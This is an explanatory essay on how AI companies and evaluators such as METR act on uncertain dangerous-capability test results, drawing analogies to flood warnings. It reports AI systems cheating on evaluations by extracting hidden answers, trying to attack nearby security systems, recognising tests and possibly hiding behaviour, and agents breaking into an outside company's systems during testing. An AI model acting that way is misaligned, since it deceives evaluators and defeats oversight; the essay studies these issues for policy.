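By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

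According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September and at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced hacking work. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The evidence therefore changed when and how OpenAI released the model, but not whether it did.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

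Google DeepMind tries to build lead time into its tests. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds that a model should reach earlier. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, the company planned to leave enough margin that a model would not pass the critical level between rounds of tests. It aimed to test whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

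In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind added protections and continued its analysis. By November the company had concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The August alert was therefore a kind of false alarm, although the company established this through more analysis rather than by waiting to see whether anyone built a weapon.

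The definition of the critical level also changed. In August, it described a model that substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it described additional expected harm on a severe scale and included attackers with moderate resources. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on another, but did not reach the new alert threshold. Google DeepMind considers the new definition a better match for real-world harm, and it may be, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the change in rating came from the models and how much from the definition. Residents of a town that redrew its flood marks after a false alarm would have the same difficulty.

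The hacking alert has the opposite problem, because it has stayed on. Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in August, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 in November. Both were above the alert threshold and below the critical level. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has the same status, according to a copy of its model card on ConductAtlas. Someone who saw only the status would not know how much the models had improved.

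These results show how the alerts work, but not what Google DeepMind's best model can do today. The company's *Model cards* lists a card dated 13 October 2026 for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

### One test with three results

In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) could not get a reliable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Its test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

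METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
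| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

These three figures measure different things, so nobody can count them like the runs of an ensemble and conclude that there is a two-in-three chance of a horizon above 40 hours. A company that wants a model to do honest work should count cheating as failure. A security team might count some of it as ability, because an attacker won't mind if the model breaks rules. But finding a hidden answer does not show that the model could do the task without one.

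METR did not treat any of the three estimates as robust. Instead, it used test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. England's duty officers similarly checked a river model against the peak upstream. METR's other evidence also had limits. The test scores came from the company whose model was being tested, and METR could not use a long-term trend to detect a model that departed from it.

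### Do companies' thresholds follow costs and losses?

The cost-loss rule should apply to AI decisions because its arithmetic isn't specific to floods. Companies have acted without waiting for certainty, which is some evidence that they follow part of the rule's logic. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune said that nobody could be sure ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

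But "cannot rule out" applies to a 0.1% chance as well as a 40% chance, so it can't serve as a threshold for action. Each possible measure needs its own threshold, as the steps at the Colne Barrier did. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents if the model is dangerous | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block dangerous requests | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
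| Delay release by three months | $600 million | $2 billion | 30% |

If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, it should block dangerous requests but not delay the release for three months. In the real cases, companies also preferred safeguards to cancelling a release. However, a company that only wanted to sell its model would have done the same, so this choice does not show that the companies weighed the options correctly.

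Real figures would be very hard to find. Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from weapons as highly uncertain because it has little historical data. It does not try to calculate the harm from the risks of AI that speeds up AI research.

Caution can hinder defenders as well as reduce sales. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies setting thresholds for hacking ability must consider the benefits to defenders. A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at first.

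### Does awkward evidence stop people from acting?

On the Vidourle, Managers lost their basis for acting when an alert did not fit their stretch of river. The AI companies described here mostly avoided this problem by including uncertain cases in their procedures. Google DeepMind, for example, has a formal status for models when it "cannot rule out" that they are at a critical level, and it applies protections to any model with that status. Like adding an upstream gauge to a town's flood plan, this gives people who follow procedures a reason to act on incomplete evidence.

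These published cases are a biased sample, because companies are more likely to announce precautions than to disclose that staff set aside a confusing result. The documents also don't show how individuals behaved. The finding about Managers is therefore only an analogy here. Researchers could test it by asking company staff and regulators what they would do if a test like METR's gave three very different results.

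Governments face a related problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks and remedies emerges slowly, so policymakers must either act on limited evidence or wait. More than 100 experts prepared the report, backed by over 30 countries and international organisations.

Emergency managers often avoid such a stark choice by taking less disruptive steps first. A government could similarly require companies to report when a model passes an alert threshold, long before it restricts any release. But a regulator may learn less by waiting than a mayor would. A mayor who waits a day gets a newer flood forecast for the same storm, but by the time a regulator gets next year's evidence about an AI model, companies may have replaced it with a more capable one.

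### Do tests match real use?

Of the five findings, the mismatch of scale on the Vidourle has the most direct support in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use, so tests before release are inadequate. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, adds that models may produce inflated test results, or that test conditions may differ materially from those in the real world.

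In biology, for example, Google DeepMind's multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need, but making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. The company therefore also considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who could use AI models for laboratory work with novices who had only the internet. The trial was closer to real use than the questions were, but it tested an earlier Gemini model.

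A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it will be in use. OpenAI tested whether models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the original task, but OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Conversely, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but a new attacker may find a method that OpenAI did not include. Testers should report the test conditions along with the score.

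A mismatch of scale also creates uncertainty for outsiders. A hospital security manager who hears that Astra can break into "many" well-defended systems still does not know whether it can break into the hospital's. Telling the makers of vulnerable software about particular flaws is more useful, and OpenAI was doing this for the two flaws that Astra found during its test.

### Do people read "High" and "cannot rule out" in the same way?

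Words such as "likely" and "possible" mean very different things to different people, and AI companies' ratings may have the same problem. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). He may only have been shortening the message for social media, but a reader of his post would think the company was surer than it was.

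News reports can make the same change. Semafor's headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) sounds certain, but the article says that ChatGPT agent "might" raise the risk. Even an attentive reader can have trouble with this distinction. A comment quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* expresses confusion about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had.

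OpenAI uses "critical" to describe what a model can do, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release, so in its view Astra had a critical capability but posed an acceptable risk.

These examples are anecdotes, so they cannot show how officials or executives usually interpret such ratings. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one with American emergency managers, randomly giving officials different descriptions of the same evaluation, such as "High as a precaution" or "a 20% chance of having reached High", and asking what they would do. Until AI companies have reliable percentages, they could at least state their estimate as a range and label it a judgement. "We think there is a 10–30% chance that this model has reached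 the threshold" would be rough, but more informative than "cannot rule out".

### Do false alarms cost companies trust?

A precautionary rating can be a false alarm, and a safeguard can block a harmless request by mistake. Anthropic called mistaken blocks inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.

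Even accurate safeguards can produce mostly false alarms if few requests are malicious. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will catch 95 malicious requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of its alarms will be false.

People can ignore a flood warning, but not a monitor that stops their task, as Astra's does for software developers who connect to it directly. Some users may switch to a competitor instead. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue. The cry-wolf effect is a greater concern in ChatGPT, because someone who has approved 50 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it.

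None of these documents measures whether false alarms reduce trust or make people careless, so the cry-wolf finding applies to AI only by analogy. The few reactions they record are mildly encouraging. Google DeepMind kept its protections against weapons misuse on Gemini 3 Pro even after deciding that the alarm over Deep Think was unfounded. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. But customers whose work is repeatedly interrupted may react differently from an organisation that specialises in these threats.

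### Few outcomes to check

Weather forecasters can compare thousands of percentage forecasts with what happened. AI companies have very few comparable outcomes, since severe harm from AI is rare and their models change quickly. After further work on two of the precautionary decisions described here, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and Google DeepMind ruled it out for Deep Think. Two cases are far too few to show whether "cannot rule out" usually means a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

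False alarms about AI systems are also hard to recognise. If a company adds safeguards and nobody makes a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried. With floods, if a town puts up barriers and stays dry, anyone can check the river gauge to see whether the town would have flooded without them.

Companies do make some forecasts that people can check. In its safety document for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI expected models to pass the High threshold for hacking "in the near future". Astra's results in September 2026 suggest that this was right, but nobody can score the forecast properly because it had no date or probability. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its models had passed the threshold. A company could instead publish the probability that its next model will pass a particular test by a particular month, and let outside testers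 check the result.

### Companies that judge their own models

Unlike a weather service, an AI company creates the hazard. It often also runs the tests, and it then decides what to do about the results. The nearest equivalent in flooding is a dam operator who decides when to release water and whether to warn the people downstream. Creating the hazard gives an AI company one advantage over a mayor facing a storm, because the company can delay or withhold a dangerous model.

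The disadvantage is that much of the harm would fall on other people. In the invented example, blocking dangerous requests costs $20 million and prevents $1 billion of harm if the danger is real, so the safeguard is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 2%. If the company would suffer only $50 million of that harm, through fines or lost customers, its private threshold is 40%. At a 10% chance of danger, the company would save money on average by leaving out a safeguard that everyone else would want.

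Outside testers help, but they are not always fully independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. Safeguards can be hard to check too. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside critique, argues that nobody outside OpenAI could realistically disprove a claim by the company that it had met its own High standard for security.

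Testing an AI system can cause the harm it is meant to warn about, whereas reading a river gauge cannot cause a flood. OpenAI describes an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security.

### The competitive cost of caution

Competition can make caution seem pointless. In the invented example, a three-month delay costs $600 million and prevents $2 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, so the threshold is 30%. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model after one month, the delay prevents only a third of the harm, about $670 million, and the threshold rises to about 90%. If the company also loses customers to the rival and the delay costs $800 million, delaying without the rival is not worthwhile even if the model is certainly dangerous.

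If both companies waited, the original 30% threshold would apply again, as long as their costs stayed the same. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate rarely has this problem, because a town's residents are no less safe if the next town doesn't evacuate.

Competition does not always prevent delay. OpenAI, for example, spent weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards. But these calculations suggest that a company's decision to release a model is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks the model is, because the company may simply expect someone else to release a similar one.

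### Models that may recognise a test

Testing can change how some AI models behave, whereas measuring a river does not change its height. These models can tell a test from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, which covers the 2026 safety report. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation.

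A good test result can therefore have more than one explanation. OpenAI tested whether models would attack nearby security systems. Astra never tried to, while Sol's rate was 56%. OpenAI attributes Astra's result to better training, and also found that Astra followed explicit restrictions more often in other tests. But a model that recognised the test as a trap could have produced the same result.

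METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR could become more worried if future models seem much better behaved, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. Flood forecasters have a simpler version of this problem when a gauge shows no rise during heavy rain, because they can send someone to look at the river. According to METR, testers need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether a model has learned to hide its behaviour, and they don't get that access in an ordinary evaluation before release.
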